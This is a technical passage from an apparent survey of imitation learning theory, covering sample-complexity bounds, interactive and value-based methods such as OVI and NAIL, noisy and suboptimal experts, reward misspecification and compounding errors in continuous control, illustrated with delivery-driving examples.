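This learner makes at most $\log_2|\mathcal R|$ mistakes. Let $A$ be the weight of the rewards that accept only the expert's answer, $B$ the weight of those that accept only the learner's, and $C$ the weight of those that accept both. The learner's answer won the vote, so $B+C\ge A+C$, which gives $B\ge A$. The update adds $A$ to the total weight and removes at least $B$, so the total never exceeds its initial value, $|\mathcal R|$. The true reward never loses weight, because the expert is always right, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After $M$ mistakes its weight is $2^M$, which can't exceed $|\mathcal R|$. With a million rewards, the learner makes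 at most 19 mistakes.

To get a policy for new questions, the learner goes through the $N$ demonstrations once and stores the voting rule it used at each of them. It then answers each new question with a randomly chosen stored rule. For this version, Joshi and colleagues use a milder update that also handles rewards between 0 and 1:

$$w(r)\;\leftarrow\;w(r)\,(1+\gamma)^{\ell_r(\hat y)}\,(1-\gamma)^{\ell_r(y)}.$$

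Here $\ell_r(\hat y)$ and $\ell_r(y)$ are the amounts by which the learner's and the expert's answers fall short of the best answer under $r$. Setting $\gamma=1$ gives back the doubling and deleting. With $\gamma=1/2$ and an optimal expert, the imitation gap is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{16\log_2|\mathcal R|+12\log_2(2/\delta)}{N}.$$

For a million rewards and $\delta=0.05$, a gap of 0.01 takes about 38,000 demonstrations. The bound doesn't depend on how many answers are possible or how many are correct. The demonstrations can come from different policies, such as those of a hundred mathematicians with different habits. But for the neural network with a million parameters, the formula gives no useful guarantee without more than 500 million demonstrations. The formula shows how the requirement scales, but it is far too loose to predict how much data a real system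 needs.

### When the expert makes mistakes

A single wrong demonstration permanently rules out the true reward when $\gamma=1$, but only halves its weight when $\gamma=1/2$. With $\gamma=1/2$, the learner's total shortfall from the best answers over the training questions is at most twice the expert's, plus $2\log_2|\mathcal R|$.

For an expert who falls short of the best value by at most $\Delta$ on average, the best choice of $\gamma$ gives an imitation gap of order

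$$\sqrt{\frac{\Delta\log|\mathcal R|}{N}}+\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{N}.$$

Ignoring constants, this is about 0.013 with a million rewards, 10,000 demonstrations and $\Delta=0.1$, compared with 0.0014 for an optimal expert. Syed and Schapire's earlier game-theoretic method achieved the slow rate for any expert in one-step problems, but the faster rate for optimal experts is new.

The guarantee here depends on prior knowledge of the expert as well as on the quality of the data, because the learner has to set $\gamma$ in advance. A learner that allows for any expert sets $\gamma$ to roughly $\sqrt{\log|\mathcal R|/N}$, so its bound shrinks only at the slow rate, even if every demonstration turns out to be optimal.

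Chakraborty and Ma (2026), in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations*, prove that no learner that gives a single answer can avoid the slow rate in general. In their example, one of two answers is correct, and the expert gives it with probability $1/2+2\varepsilon$. For a gap of $\varepsilon=0.01$, the expert is right 52% of the time, and the learner needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2=10{,}000$ demonstrations to work out which answer is more common, whereas one demonstration from an optimal expert would be enough.

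If the learner may submit both answers and only the better one counts, it needs no demonstrations at all. Chakraborty and Ma show that with $k\ge2$ answers the required number of demonstrations is of order

$$\frac1\varepsilon\Big(\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{\log k}+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

however good or bad the expert is. The matching lower bound already holds for optimal experts, so a second try removes the advantage of an optimal expert from the worst-case rate. The comparison is generous to the learner, since its best answer out of $k$ competes with a single answer from the expert. It suits tasks such as programming, where tests can pick out the working solution.

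### Two steps, and a reward that the learner already knows

Knowing the reward is enough to choose the best action in a one-step problem, but *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) shows that it is not enough at a horizon of 2. In the paper's lower bound, even a learner that knows the reward exactly and can ask an optimal expert for advice at any time needs on the order of $X/\varepsilon$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's performance in a task with about $X$ states.

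In a small town, for example, a delivery car starts at one of 1,000 rare junctions on 4% of days, with each junction equally likely. On other days, its choices don't affect the reward. Each junction has one turn that leads to the depot, which gives a reward of 1, and another that leads to a dead end, which gives 0. The learner knows both rewards but not which turn leads where, and learning the answer at one junction doesn't help it at the others.

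At a junction it has never visited, the learner has to guess, and it loses 0.5 on average. To reduce its gap to 0.01, it must have visited at least half of the junctions, since $0.04\times0.5\times0.5=0.01$. It starts at a rare junction on one day in 25, so visiting half of them, or 500, takes at least 12,500 days on average. At each one, it can ask the expert or try a turn and see where it leads. Either way, it learns which turn to take there, but nothing about the other junctions. If the learner knows that the expert is optimal, it can infer that the expert would drive to the depot, but it could already have worked that out from the reward.

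The learner does not know which turn leads to which destination. The expert's action-value function $Q^{\pi^E}$ contains this information, because it assigns a value of 1 to the turn to the depot and 0 to the other turn. Viano and colleagues therefore ask whether a learner can succeed if it has a small class $\mathcal Q$ of candidate value functions that includes the expert's.

### Two candidate value functions and no one to ask

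Recordings alone are not enough, even if $\mathcal Q$ has only two members. In a variant of the town example, each junction has one turn to a west gate and one to an east gate. Each gate has two buttons, and pressing the correct one gives a reward of 1. Everyone knows the correct button at the west gate. The expert also knows the correct button at the east gate but always drives west, so the recordings never show it.

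Both turns are worth 1 to the expert, who can open either gate. The learner knows everything about the expert's values except which button works in the east, so two candidate value functions cover every possible layout of the town. The recordings never show the east gate. At an unrecorded junction, the learner can't tell which turn leads west, so it ends up in the east half the time and presses the wrong button there half the time, losing 0.25 on average. If the rare junctions come up on 8% of days, keeping the gap to 0.01 again requires recordings of at least half of them, which takes about 6,250 drives.

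Knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't help here, just as it didn't with the two gears in the snow task. But a learner that drives to the east gate once and asks which button to press can then open both gates, so it no longer matters which turn it takes. This example comes from the offline lower bound of Viano and colleagues, which is also of order $X/\varepsilon$ at a horizon of 2.

Learners that derive their policy entirely from value functions do even worse. Suppose there is only one starting junction. Behavior cloning solves this task after one recording, because it copies the turn west. But both candidate value functions assign the same value to both turns, so a policy built from them takes each turn half the time. It loses at least 0.25 in one of the two possible towns, even with unlimited recordings.

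SPOIL, an offline method that Moulin, Neu and Viano published in 2025, builds its policy in this way. Its guarantee requires a richer class, one that contains the value function of every policy the learner might produce. The two-member class doesn't meet this requirement, because a learner that presses the wrong button in the east has a different value at the junction. When Viano and colleagues ran SPOIL 500 times on a task of this kind, its average loss stayed constant however much data it had. They also prove that the class need only contain the expert's value function if the expert is optimal and its drives cover every state the learner might reach. They don't consider that coverage easy to achieve in practice.

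### How OVI uses the expert's advice

OVI, short for On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning, is their interactive method. As in the recoverability bound, the imitation gap is the sum of what each of the learner's actions would cost if the expert took over next. The learner doesn't know the expert's value function, but it knows that the function is in $\mathcal Q$, so the worst case over $\mathcal Q$ is an upper bound:

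$$J(\pi^E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max_{Q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{s_h\sim\hat\pi}\big[Q_h(s_h,\pi^E)-Q_h(s_h,\hat\pi)\big].$$

Here $Q_h(s,\pi)$ is the average of $Q_h(s,a)$ over the actions that $\pi$ takes in state $s$. OVI makes the right side small one step of the task at a time, starting with $h=1$:

1. Drive many times with the policy learned for the earlier steps, stop at step $h$, and ask the expert for an action there.
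2. Start with a policy for step $h$ that chooses every action equally often.
3. Find the function in $\mathcal Q$ under which the expert's actions beat the current policy's by the most.
4. Multiply the policy's probability of each action by $e^{\eta Q_h(s,a)}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat the last two steps $K$ times and use the average of the $K$ policies.

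The order matters because the states the car reaches at step $h$ depend only on earlier steps, so the data for step $h$ stay valid while OVI adjusts the policy for that step. In the town with two gates, OVI takes both turns at the junctions, reaches both gates, and learns from the expert which button works in the east.

OVI reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ after a number of expert queries of order

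$$\frac{H^5R^4\log|A|\,\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)}{\varepsilon^4},$$

leaving out further logarithms, where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|A|$ the number of actions. The number of states doesn't appear, and neither does any class of policies. The powers are very high, though. For a ten-step task with a total reward of at most 1 and a gap of 0.1, the formula gives a billion queries even without the logarithms. A variant called OVI+ reduces the number of queries to order $H^3R^2\log(|\mathcal Q|/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$, or about 100,000 in the same example, but it still needs as many drives as before. Another variant reduces both numbers but has to go through a list of all the value functions, which is impractical for neural networks. Viano and colleagues leave open whether value-based methods can achieve the much milder dependence on the horizon that cloning has.

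None of these bounds requires an optimal expert. OVI competes with whatever expert it asks, provided that $\mathcal Q$ contains that expert's value function.

### Where optimality comes back in

The expert's optimality matters when the learner converts a policy class into a value class. As in the one-step case, the learner can assign, for each policy, the maximum value to every action the policy might take and zero to every other action. Viano and colleagues show that OVI still works with these artificial values if the expert is optimal at every state. The expert can't be optimal only at the states it visits itself, because OVI also queries the expert at other states.

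They also show what goes wrong with a suboptimal expert. Suppose that at each step one of two buttons gives a reward of 1, and the expert presses that button 90% of the time. The artificial values are the same for both buttons, so a policy built from them presses each half the time. Its expected total reward is $0.5H$ instead of the expert's $0.9H$, no matter how often the learner queries the expert.

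Value functions can also be much simpler than policies when the expert is suboptimal. In another of their examples, an expert chooses between two equally safe actions based on a complicated pattern in a camera image and never takes an unsafe third action. With only 20 black-and-white pixels, a class that covers every such expert has a $\log_2|\Pi|$ of more than a million. A value function with two parameters covers them all because it only has to separate the safe actions from the unsafe one. These experts earn half of the best possible reward because they make a bad choice at the next step, but their values are still simple because the choice between the two safe actions has no consequences.

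This advantage doesn't always hold. If the pattern decided which action was safe, the value function would have to contain the pattern too. The table shows which classes are enough in tasks of two or more steps when the learner doesn't know the transitions. "Enough" means the required data grow with the logarithm of the class size, not with the number of states.

| The learner's class contains | Recordings only | With questions to the expert |
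|---|---|---|
| the true reward | not enough | not enough |
| the expert's value function | not enough | enough, with OVI |
| the expert's policy | enough, with behavior cloning | enough, with DAgger |

### Whole answers as single actions

Joshi and colleagues need only a small reward class, even for a long-horizon task such as writing a proof, where one would expect knowing the reward not to be enough. A written proof has thousands of words, and a language model produces it one token, or word fragment, at a time.

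Both results hold because the transitions are known in text generation, where each new token is added to the end of the text. In the town example, the reward at the depot was known, but not which turn led there. A language model's tokens fully determine the text, so it can treat the complete answer as one action, which turns the task into a one-step problem.

Joshi and colleagues note that the same trick works for unknown transitions if they are deterministic and the learner has a finite list of possibilities. It therefore applies to the town with the depot, which is deterministic, but the list must contain all $2^{1000}$ possible layouts of the 1,000 junctions. The logarithm of that number is proportional to the number of junctions, so the bound is again of order $X/\varepsilon$, which matches the lower bound.

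Treating an answer as one action makes the voting learner computationally demanding. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and the learner has to find the one with the most weight. It also has to store a weight for every reward, and the number of rewards grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Joshi and colleagues leave a practical version for future work.

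OVI avoids both problems by working token by token. It makes 100 choices among 50,000 tokens, and it replaces the stored weights with a search for a single value function, which standard neural network training can approximate. But it needs an expert that can continue the learner's unfinished text, and a class of value functions that includes the expert's, which gives the probability that the expert would reach a correct result from each partial answer. Viano and colleagues compare such a class to process reward models, which score the individual steps of a solution. They compare the questions to the expert to on-policy distillation, in which a small language model learns from a larger one's feedback on the smaller model's text.

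The saving is in computation, and the guarantees still require an enormous number of queries. For 1,000 tokens and a gap of 0.1, the formulas give $10^{19}$ queries for OVI and $10^{11}$ for OVI+, again ignoring logarithms. Neither group has tested its method on language models.

### Small learners and a larger expert

Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), swinging up a pendulum (Pendulum) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). The experts were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. The learners had the same number of layers but widths of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64. The offline methods, behavior cloning and SPOIL, received 10 expert trajectories. The interactive methods, DAgger and OVI, had 10 rounds, and the expert labeled one of the learner's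 trajectories in each round. They ran each combination with 50 random seeds.

Cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks at the full width of 64, but their performance fell as the networks shrank. OVI had the best results across the range of widths and still performed well with only two units per layer. SPOIL generally declined faster than OVI, most clearly on CartPole and Acrobot. This fits the theory, in which SPOIL needs a network that can represent many value functions and OVI needs one that can represent the expert's.

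The best methods depended on the task. In runs that varied the amount of data, the two value-based methods clearly beat cloning and DAgger on CartPole and Acrobot. The two interactive methods did best on Pendulum and LunarLander, so querying the expert mattered more there than learning values.

The version of OVI in these experiments differs from the one in the theorem. It learns one policy for all steps, approximates the updates with neural networks, and works better when it also trains on states from the expert's trajectories. Network width is also only a rough measure of what a network can represent. Every method learned from the same well-trained experts, so the results are evidence for combining value functions with interaction but don't show whether an optimal expert is easier to imitate.

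Another experiment used a larger version of the town with two gates. OVI closed its reward gap to the expert much faster than DAgger did, but its trajectories stayed as different from the expert's as they were at the start. DAgger's trajectories became steadily more like the expert's.

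## When demonstrations are not optimal

The experts in those experiments had trained until they were good at their tasks. Many real demonstrators are less reliable. A delivery driver may take wrong turns at random, keep up a bad habit, or drive in a way that the learner can't reproduce. Even a flawless driver can leave the learner unprepared to recover from mistakes, because the recordings contain no recoveries. These problems have different remedies. The last is addressed by making the demonstrations slightly worse, so that they include recoveries.

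### Random slips

The imitation gap compares the learner with the expert who gave the demonstrations. If that expert sometimes makes mistakes, a learner that copies the expert perfectly will make them too, so a learner might instead aim for what the expert would have done without the mistakes. In one-step problems, an expert who falls short of the best value slows learning from the fast rate to the slow rate. Over a long task, mistakes can make offline learning practically impossible.

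*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* models the slips as a mixture. At each step the expert follows a clean policy $\pi^E$ with probability $1-\eta$, and otherwise takes an action from a noise policy $\nu$:

$$\pi^{E}_{\eta,h}(a\mid s)=(1-\eta)\,\pi^E_h(a\mid s)+\eta\,\nu_h(a\mid s).$$

The recordings come from $\pi^E_\eta$, but the learner has to match the value of $\pi^E$. Suppose it knows $\eta$ and $\nu$. It can then add the same noise to every candidate policy, and pick the candidate whose noisy version makes the recordings most probable. If the clean expert is deterministic, this works, but the bound on the number of demonstrations is larger than for clean data by a factor of order

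$$(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}.$$

| Noise level $\eta$ | $H=10$ | $H=100$ | $H=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 24,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.5 | 46,000 | about $10^{46}$ |

The factor stays small while the expected number of slips per drive, $\eta H$, is around 1 or below. Beyond that, the factor grows exponentially with the horizon.

A version of the paper's lower bound shows why no offline method can avoid this. A driver passes through 99 junctions, and a slip at any of them leaves the car in a ditch for the rest of the day. The route ends at a gate with two buttons. A clean driver, who never slips, always presses the same button, which opens the gate and earns the only reward. A driver who slips at the gate presses either button with equal probability. The learner already knows the right turns, so it only has to find out which button the clean driver presses.

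With $\eta=0.1$, a recorded drive reaches the gate with probability $0.9^{99}$, or about once in 34,000 drives. All the other recordings end in a ditch and contain no information about the button. As with the two gears in the snow task, knowing that the clean driver is optimal doesn't help. Ordinary cloning would reproduce the noisy driver and deliver a parcel about as rarely.

A learner that can ask the same noisy driver questions avoids this problem. It drives without slips, reaches the gate every time, and asks there. Each answer is right 95% of the time, so a majority vote over three drives finds the button with probability above 99%. In general, when the learner compares its policy with the noisy expert's answers in states it visits itself, the exponential factor shrinks to $(1-\eta)^{-2}$, which is 1.2 at this noise level.

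The paper's algorithm, NAIL, starts with equal weight on every candidate policy. In each round it draws a candidate at every step according to the weights, drives, and asks the noisy expert for an action in each state it reached. It then raises the weight of the candidates whose noisy versions best predict those answers. For an error of $\varepsilon$, measured by the squared Hellinger distance between whole drives, it needs on the order of

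$$\frac{H^2\log|\Pi|}{(1-\eta)^2\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. This is a lot, but it is polynomial in the horizon.

A second algorithm, NAILGUN, works when the noise is unknown, provided that the clean expert is deterministic. If the noise puts at most probability $\rho$ on any single action, the expert takes the clean action with probability at least $1-\eta$ and any given wrong action with probability at most $\eta\rho$. The clean action is therefore the most common one whenever $\eta(1+\rho)<1$. When a known upper limit on $\eta$ satisfies this condition, the number of rounds doesn't depend on the horizon. The condition fits careless errors such as typos, but not a driver who makes the same mistake most of the time.

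NAIL is a form of on-policy distillation, with the learner as the student and the noisy expert as the teacher. The experiments compare a practical version of it with standard on-policy distillation and with cloning. In one task, a small transformer adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes the running sum after each. The noisy teacher replaces a digit with a random one 20% of the time, and after its first wrong digit it writes only random digits. Only about 0.3% of its solutions are free of errors. Cloning had learned nothing after a million of these solutions, and standard on-policy distillation also learned nothing. Both variants of NAIL reached perfect accuracy. With a noise-free teacher, cloning learned fastest.

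Querying the teacher was therefore not enough. In standard distillation, the student samples its tokens at random, so it often makes an early error, and the teacher's feedback is useless from then on. In the NAIL variants, the student always writes its most probable token, which keeps the text sensible for longer. The rule that one error makes everything after it random is deliberately harsh and suits the theory.

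The other experiment used grade-school math problems, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. Raising the teacher's sampling temperature from 1 to 4, which makes unlikely tokens much more common, cut its accuracy from 60% to zero. Students that cloned this teacher, or learned from it by standard distillation, also fell to zero, from a starting accuracy of 9%. Students trained with at least one of the two NAIL variants rose above 9%, so a teacher that never solves a problem can evidently still provide a useful training signal for the next token. The main text and the appendix report conflicting results for the other variant.

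### Habits that look like preferences

A driver with a bad habit makes the same mistake every day, so averaging over recordings doesn't remove it. How a learner treats the habit depends on whether the learner infers a reward.

Suppose a driver always takes an old cobbled road that needs 14 minutes, although a smooth road needs 10. Only time matters, but the learner doesn't know that. It considers rewards that subtract one point per minute and add $w$ points per kilometer of cobbles, and the old road has one kilometer of them. If the driver is optimal, then

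$$-14+w\ge-10,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w\ge4.$$

The learner infers that the driver likes cobbles. In the driver's own town this does no further damage, because the learner takes the old road and loses the same 4 minutes as the driver. In another district, it must choose between a smooth 10-minute road and a 20-minute road with three kilometers of cobbles. Under the inferred reward, the cobbled road scores at least $-20+12=-8$ and the smooth one scores $-10$. The learner therefore takes the cobbled road and loses 10 minutes, a mistake the driver may never have made.

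A method that matches the driver's occupancy measure also takes the old road and loses 4 minutes. But it infers nothing about cobbles, so it transfers nothing to the other district, whether false or useful.

Assuming the driver is soft-optimal doesn't fix this problem. Under such a model, mistakes are less likely than the right choice. If the driver takes the cobbled road on 100 days out of 100, every increase in $w$ makes the recordings more probable, so a consistent habit is mistaken for a strong preference.

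*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies which wrong assumptions about the expert an inverse method can tolerate. If the inferred reward must have the same optimal policies as the true one, a method that assumes strict optimality tolerates no error in that assumption. For example, suppose the model predicts that the expert uses all the optimal actions in each state. If a real expert behaves differently, either no reward explains the behavior, or the rewards that do explain it have different optimal policies from the true one.

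Boltzmann rationality, a soft-optimal model, tolerates a much wider range of experts. Skalse and Abate describe that range exactly, by the same standard. The expert must give every action some probability, and the most probable actions in each state must be the optimal ones, but the probabilities can be quite different from the model's. This allows a driver who takes the best road 40% of the time and two worse roads 30% each, but not a driver with the cobblestone habit. The maximum-entropy model's tolerance is somewhere between those of the other two models.

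All of these models fail when the discount factor or transition probabilities are wrong. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu got better results with a discount factor lower than the expert's, but they measured agreement with the expert's actions. This doesn't show that the inferred reward was correct, because an incorrect reward can also predict actions well in the environment where the learner inferred it.

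Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild misspecification of the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. One way this can happen is through the logarithm in the soft-optimal model. With $\beta=5$, if a driver takes a road with probability 0.001 instead of 0.0001, their behavior changes on fewer than one day in a thousand, but the inferred value of that road rises by $\log(10)/5$, or about 0.46, nearly half the value of the best road at the fork.

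### What mistakes can reveal

Mistakes are less harmful, and sometimes useful, if the learner knows something about them. An optimal driver who always takes the north road doesn't show how much worse the center road is. But if a trainee always takes the center road, and the company knows that the trainee loses at most 0.4 per drive, then the center road can be at most 0.4 worse than the north road.

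*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti et al., 2024) analyzes the general case of combining demonstrations from an optimal expert with demonstrations from suboptimal ones. It finds that the suboptimal experts can significantly shrink the set of compatible rewards, though the method still starts from an optimal expert.

Shortsighted behavior can be informative in a similar way. A driver who looks only one street ahead plans badly, but compares two streets directly at each choice. An optimal driver compares everything that follows each choice, so a large reward at the depot can hide any difference between the streets on the way there. The shortsighted driver's choices therefore reveal more about the streets, provided the learner knows that the driver is shortsighted. A learner that assumed the driver was optimal would again infer the wrong reward.

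Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, drop the optimal expert altogether. Each of $K$ demonstrators comes with a declared limit $\epsilon^k$ on how much value they lose, and the learner keeps the rewards that respect every limit:

$$\mathcal R(\mathcal D)=\bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\Big\{r:\;\max_\pi J_r(\pi)-J_r(\pi^k)\le\epsilon^k\Big\}.$$

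Setting $\epsilon^k=0$ for a single demonstrator gives the usual assumption that the expert is optimal. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of possible rewards but never enlarge it, and the true reward stays in the set if the declared limits are correct. If the trainee loses 0.4 but the company declares a limit of 0.3, the learner discards the true reward, just as it would if it wrongly assumed the expert was optimal.

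The set can still be far too large. With only the center-road trainee, it still includes a reward under which the north road is worthless, because nobody has driven there. Kim and colleagues give a sufficient condition for a new demonstrator to strictly shrink the set: the declared limit is smaller than the share of time the newcomer spends on new state-action pairs, divided by the number of pairs already covered. If earlier drivers covered 100 pairs and the newcomer spends 10% of the time on new ones, the limit must be below 0.001. This is less strict than it looks, because they scale rewards so that the values of all state-action pairs add up to 1.

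They also bound how suboptimal the best policy can look under the rewards that remain. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators has small declared limits and nearly the same occupancy measure as an optimal expert. Another allows every demonstrator to be far from optimal, but it requires that some demonstrator's nearly exact limit rule out each seriously wrong reward. Both conditions are hard to check in practice because they depend on the behavior of an optimal expert, whom the learner has never seen. The remaining rewards also always include useless ones, such as a constant reward, so the learner needs a further rule for choosing among them.

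Rankings are another source of information about mistakes. In 2019 Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ordered from worst to best. It fits a reward $R$ for whole trajectories $\tau$ so that better-ranked ones tend to score higher:

$$\Pr(\tau_i\text{ ranks above }\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)}+e^{R(\tau_j)}}.$$

Suppose three recorded drives broke 3, 2 and 1 parcels and are ranked from worst to best in that order. The fitted reward penalizes each broken parcel, so a policy trained on it is trained to break none and can beat all three drivers. A method that matches average features would target two broken parcels. A follow-up called D-REX needs no human ranking. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the clone, and assumes that noisier drives are worse.

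Kim and colleagues point out that a ranking gives no information about drivers who are equally good at different things. They also construct datasets on which both ranking and a maximum-entropy method return a reward that is wrong by a constant amount, while the error bound for their own method can be made arbitrarily small. The first two methods fit a single reward to all the data, so the most frequent behavior can outweigh the most informative. Kim and colleagues' method outperformed the baselines in a grid world and in fine-tuning a language model.

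### An expert the learner cannot copy

An optimal expert may still be a poor example for a particular learner to follow. A human driver reads a police officer's hand signals, which a self-driving car may not recognize. A robot with shorter legs can't walk exactly as a person does. In both cases, the learner's policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy, so no amount of data lets the learner match the expert completely.

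A clumsy learner can use less of an expert's optimal route when that route depends more on skill. Suppose the expert saves three minutes by driving through a narrow alley, but the learner's steering is too coarse for it. If the learner clones the expert, it drives to the alley and gets stuck. The best policy it can carry out stays on the main road, where the expert never drives.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) separates the statistical difficulty from the computational one. If the learner knows the transitions, a tournament between policies needs few demonstrations. The tournament finds the test that best distinguishes each pair of policies, then selects the policy whose largest mismatch with the demonstrations on any of these tests is smallest. The resulting gap is linear in the effective horizon. It is at most three times the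 smallest occupancy mismatch in the class, plus a sampling error that shrinks at the slow rate. However, comparing every pair is computationally impractical for large policy classes, since a million policies form half a trillion pairs and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

No efficient method works in every case. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues adapt a lower bound by Jia and colleagues in which the number of queries needed grows in proportion to the size of the policy class. That class can have up to $2^H$ members for a task of $H$ steps, or about a billion at 30 steps. The bound holds even if the learner knows the true reward and can ask for the expert's value of any action.

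They therefore add a condition on the policy class. Let the advantage $A_r^\pi(s,a)$ be the amount by which action $a$ beats the average action of policy $\pi$ in state $s$ under reward $r$. The condition concerns how much of the possible improvement in the expert's states the learner's class can achieve:

$$\epsilon_\Pi=\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\,r\in\mathcal R}\Big(\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi^E}\big[\max_a A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]-\max_{\pi'\in\Pi}\mathbb E_{s\sim\pi^E,\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_r^\pi(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

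The first term uses the best action in every state, while the second is limited to what a single policy in the class can do. The difference is zero if the class always contains a policy that makes the best improvement, whether or not it contains one that copies the expert exactly. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues call this difference the policy completeness error and require it to stay below a constant as the horizon grows.

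Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between updating a reward and updating the policy, as OPT-AIL does. For the policy update it places the learner directly in recorded states and works backward from the last step, so the learner doesn't have to find the whole route by trial and error. This takes a simulator that can start from any state. With unlimited expert data, the imitation gap is at most

$$H\epsilon_\Pi+H^2\epsilon+H\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{n}},$$

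where $\epsilon$ is the error of the policy search and $n$ the number of rounds. More computation shrinks the last two terms but not the first. With $H=100$ and $\epsilon_\Pi=0.1$, the learner may stay 10 behind the expert forever. The dependence on the horizon is linear only because of the condition, since $\epsilon_\Pi$ can be as large as $H$. The reward class must contain the true reward, but the expert doesn't have to be optimal.

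Practicing in the expert's states can waste effort if the learner will never reach those states itself. For example, if the expert drives through an alley and the learner never gets to the middle of it, starting the learner there prepares it for a situation it won't face. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues show that it can be better to add starting states from a weaker driver with the same limitations as the learner, as long as that driver visits the states the learner's best policy would visit.

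The GUITAR experiments included a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. In one version a barrier blocked the expert's route, and in the other a time limit kept the learner from reaching the second half of the maze. When the mismatch was severe, GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the task. A variant that started only from expert states failed, as did one that always started at the entrance. In other tasks, the learner's limbs differed in length from the expert's, and GUITAR again learned faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Behavioral cloning did poorly throughout.

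In the main experiments, the extra states came from the best policy the learner could carry out. Anyone with recordings of that policy could clone it, so the comparison shows where practice helps most, not what a realistic dataset would achieve. The analysis also ignores whether any policy can recover from a mistake, so it is of little use for tasks where recovery may be impossible.

### Flawless data that shows too little

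The remaining problem can occur even when the expert is optimal, noise-free and easy to represent. Such an expert rarely leaves the correct trajectory, so the demonstrations rarely show how to return to it. The resulting loss in the imitator's performance is at most quadratic in the horizon for discrete actions, but can be exponential for continuous ones.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* includes a one-line example. Let $x_t$ be the car's distance from the center of its lane and $u_t$ the steering correction, with

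$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t.$$

Since $\rho$ is above 1, deviations grow unless someone corrects them. $\xi$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, and the learner doesn't know which. The expert knows $\xi$ and steers $u=-\xi\rho x$, which brings the car back to the center in one step. But the expert is never off center, so every recording shows $x=0$ and $u=0$.

Suppose the learner corrects in proportion to the deviation, with $u=kx$. Each step multiplies its deviation by $k+\rho$ if the sign is positive and by $k-\rho$ if it is negative. For any $k$, at least one of these factors has an absolute value of at least $\rho$. With $\rho=1.2$, an initial error of one millimeter grows to about nine meters in 50 steps. The learner can infer from the expert's optimality that it should return to the center, but not which way to steer. If it also knew the dynamics, it could steer correctly from the first step.

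In one dimension, a more sophisticated policy can identify the sign while driving. The paper proves that in higher dimensions, there are tasks with unstable systems on which every offline learner's error is at least of order $2^H$ times the error it could achieve on the expert's own states, until the learner's error reaches a constant. This holds even if the policy is random and uses the whole history of the drive.

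A learner's error can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where deviations die out without any steering. The proof uses two such systems, each with an expert who keeps it stable. Either expert's steering would destabilize the other system, and the learner can't tell from the recordings which system it is in. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it wouldn't imitate the expert. For smooth policies that are deterministic, or whose randomness doesn't depend on the state, the error over $H$ steps grows at least as fast as $1.05^H$, up to a threshold. This growth factor is about 131 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result holds for any method that learns such a policy from recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning and methods that are given the reward.

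Surprisingly, random steering beat every learned policy in experiments on this system. As training continued, the clone's error on held-out expert data fell while its error on the road rose. Low prediction error on an optimal expert's data is therefore not evidence that the clone will drive well.

One remedy is to change the policy so that it predicts several actions at once and carries them out without observing the state in between. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can be enough. Roboticists already do this, and usually say it helps with planning or incomplete observations. In the proof, it helps because the learner reacts less often, so if the system is stable on its own, a deviation has time to die out before the learner can amplify it.

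If the system is unstable, the lower bound means that an offline learner's only option is to use different data. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* shows that plain behavior cloning is enough if the expert's states are sufficiently spread out and the expert's actions correct deviations. The error in deployment is then larger than the error on expert data by a factor that grows only linearly with the horizon.

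Noise injection produces such data deliberately. The expert chooses an action, the system adds a small random disturbance before carrying it out, and the recording keeps the expert's original choice. In the lane example, a disturbance of one centimeter puts the car at $x=0.01$. The expert's next correction is $-0.012$ if the sign is positive and $+0.012$ if it is negative, so one recording is enough to determine the sign, which no number of perfect drives would reveal. The disturbed drives earn less reward than perfect ones, but the learner performs better when trained on them.

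Zhang and colleagues prove that disturbances of a fixed size, equally strong in all directions, are enough to avoid exponential growth. The disturbances don't have to reach every possible state, because they push the system in the same directions a learner's errors would. The expert also doesn't have to watch the learner act, as it does in DAgger. On a simulated running robot, sufficiently strong noise worked about as well as methods that collect data in several rounds. On a humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies reached poor states, and than DART, an earlier method that adapts the noise to the learner's errors.

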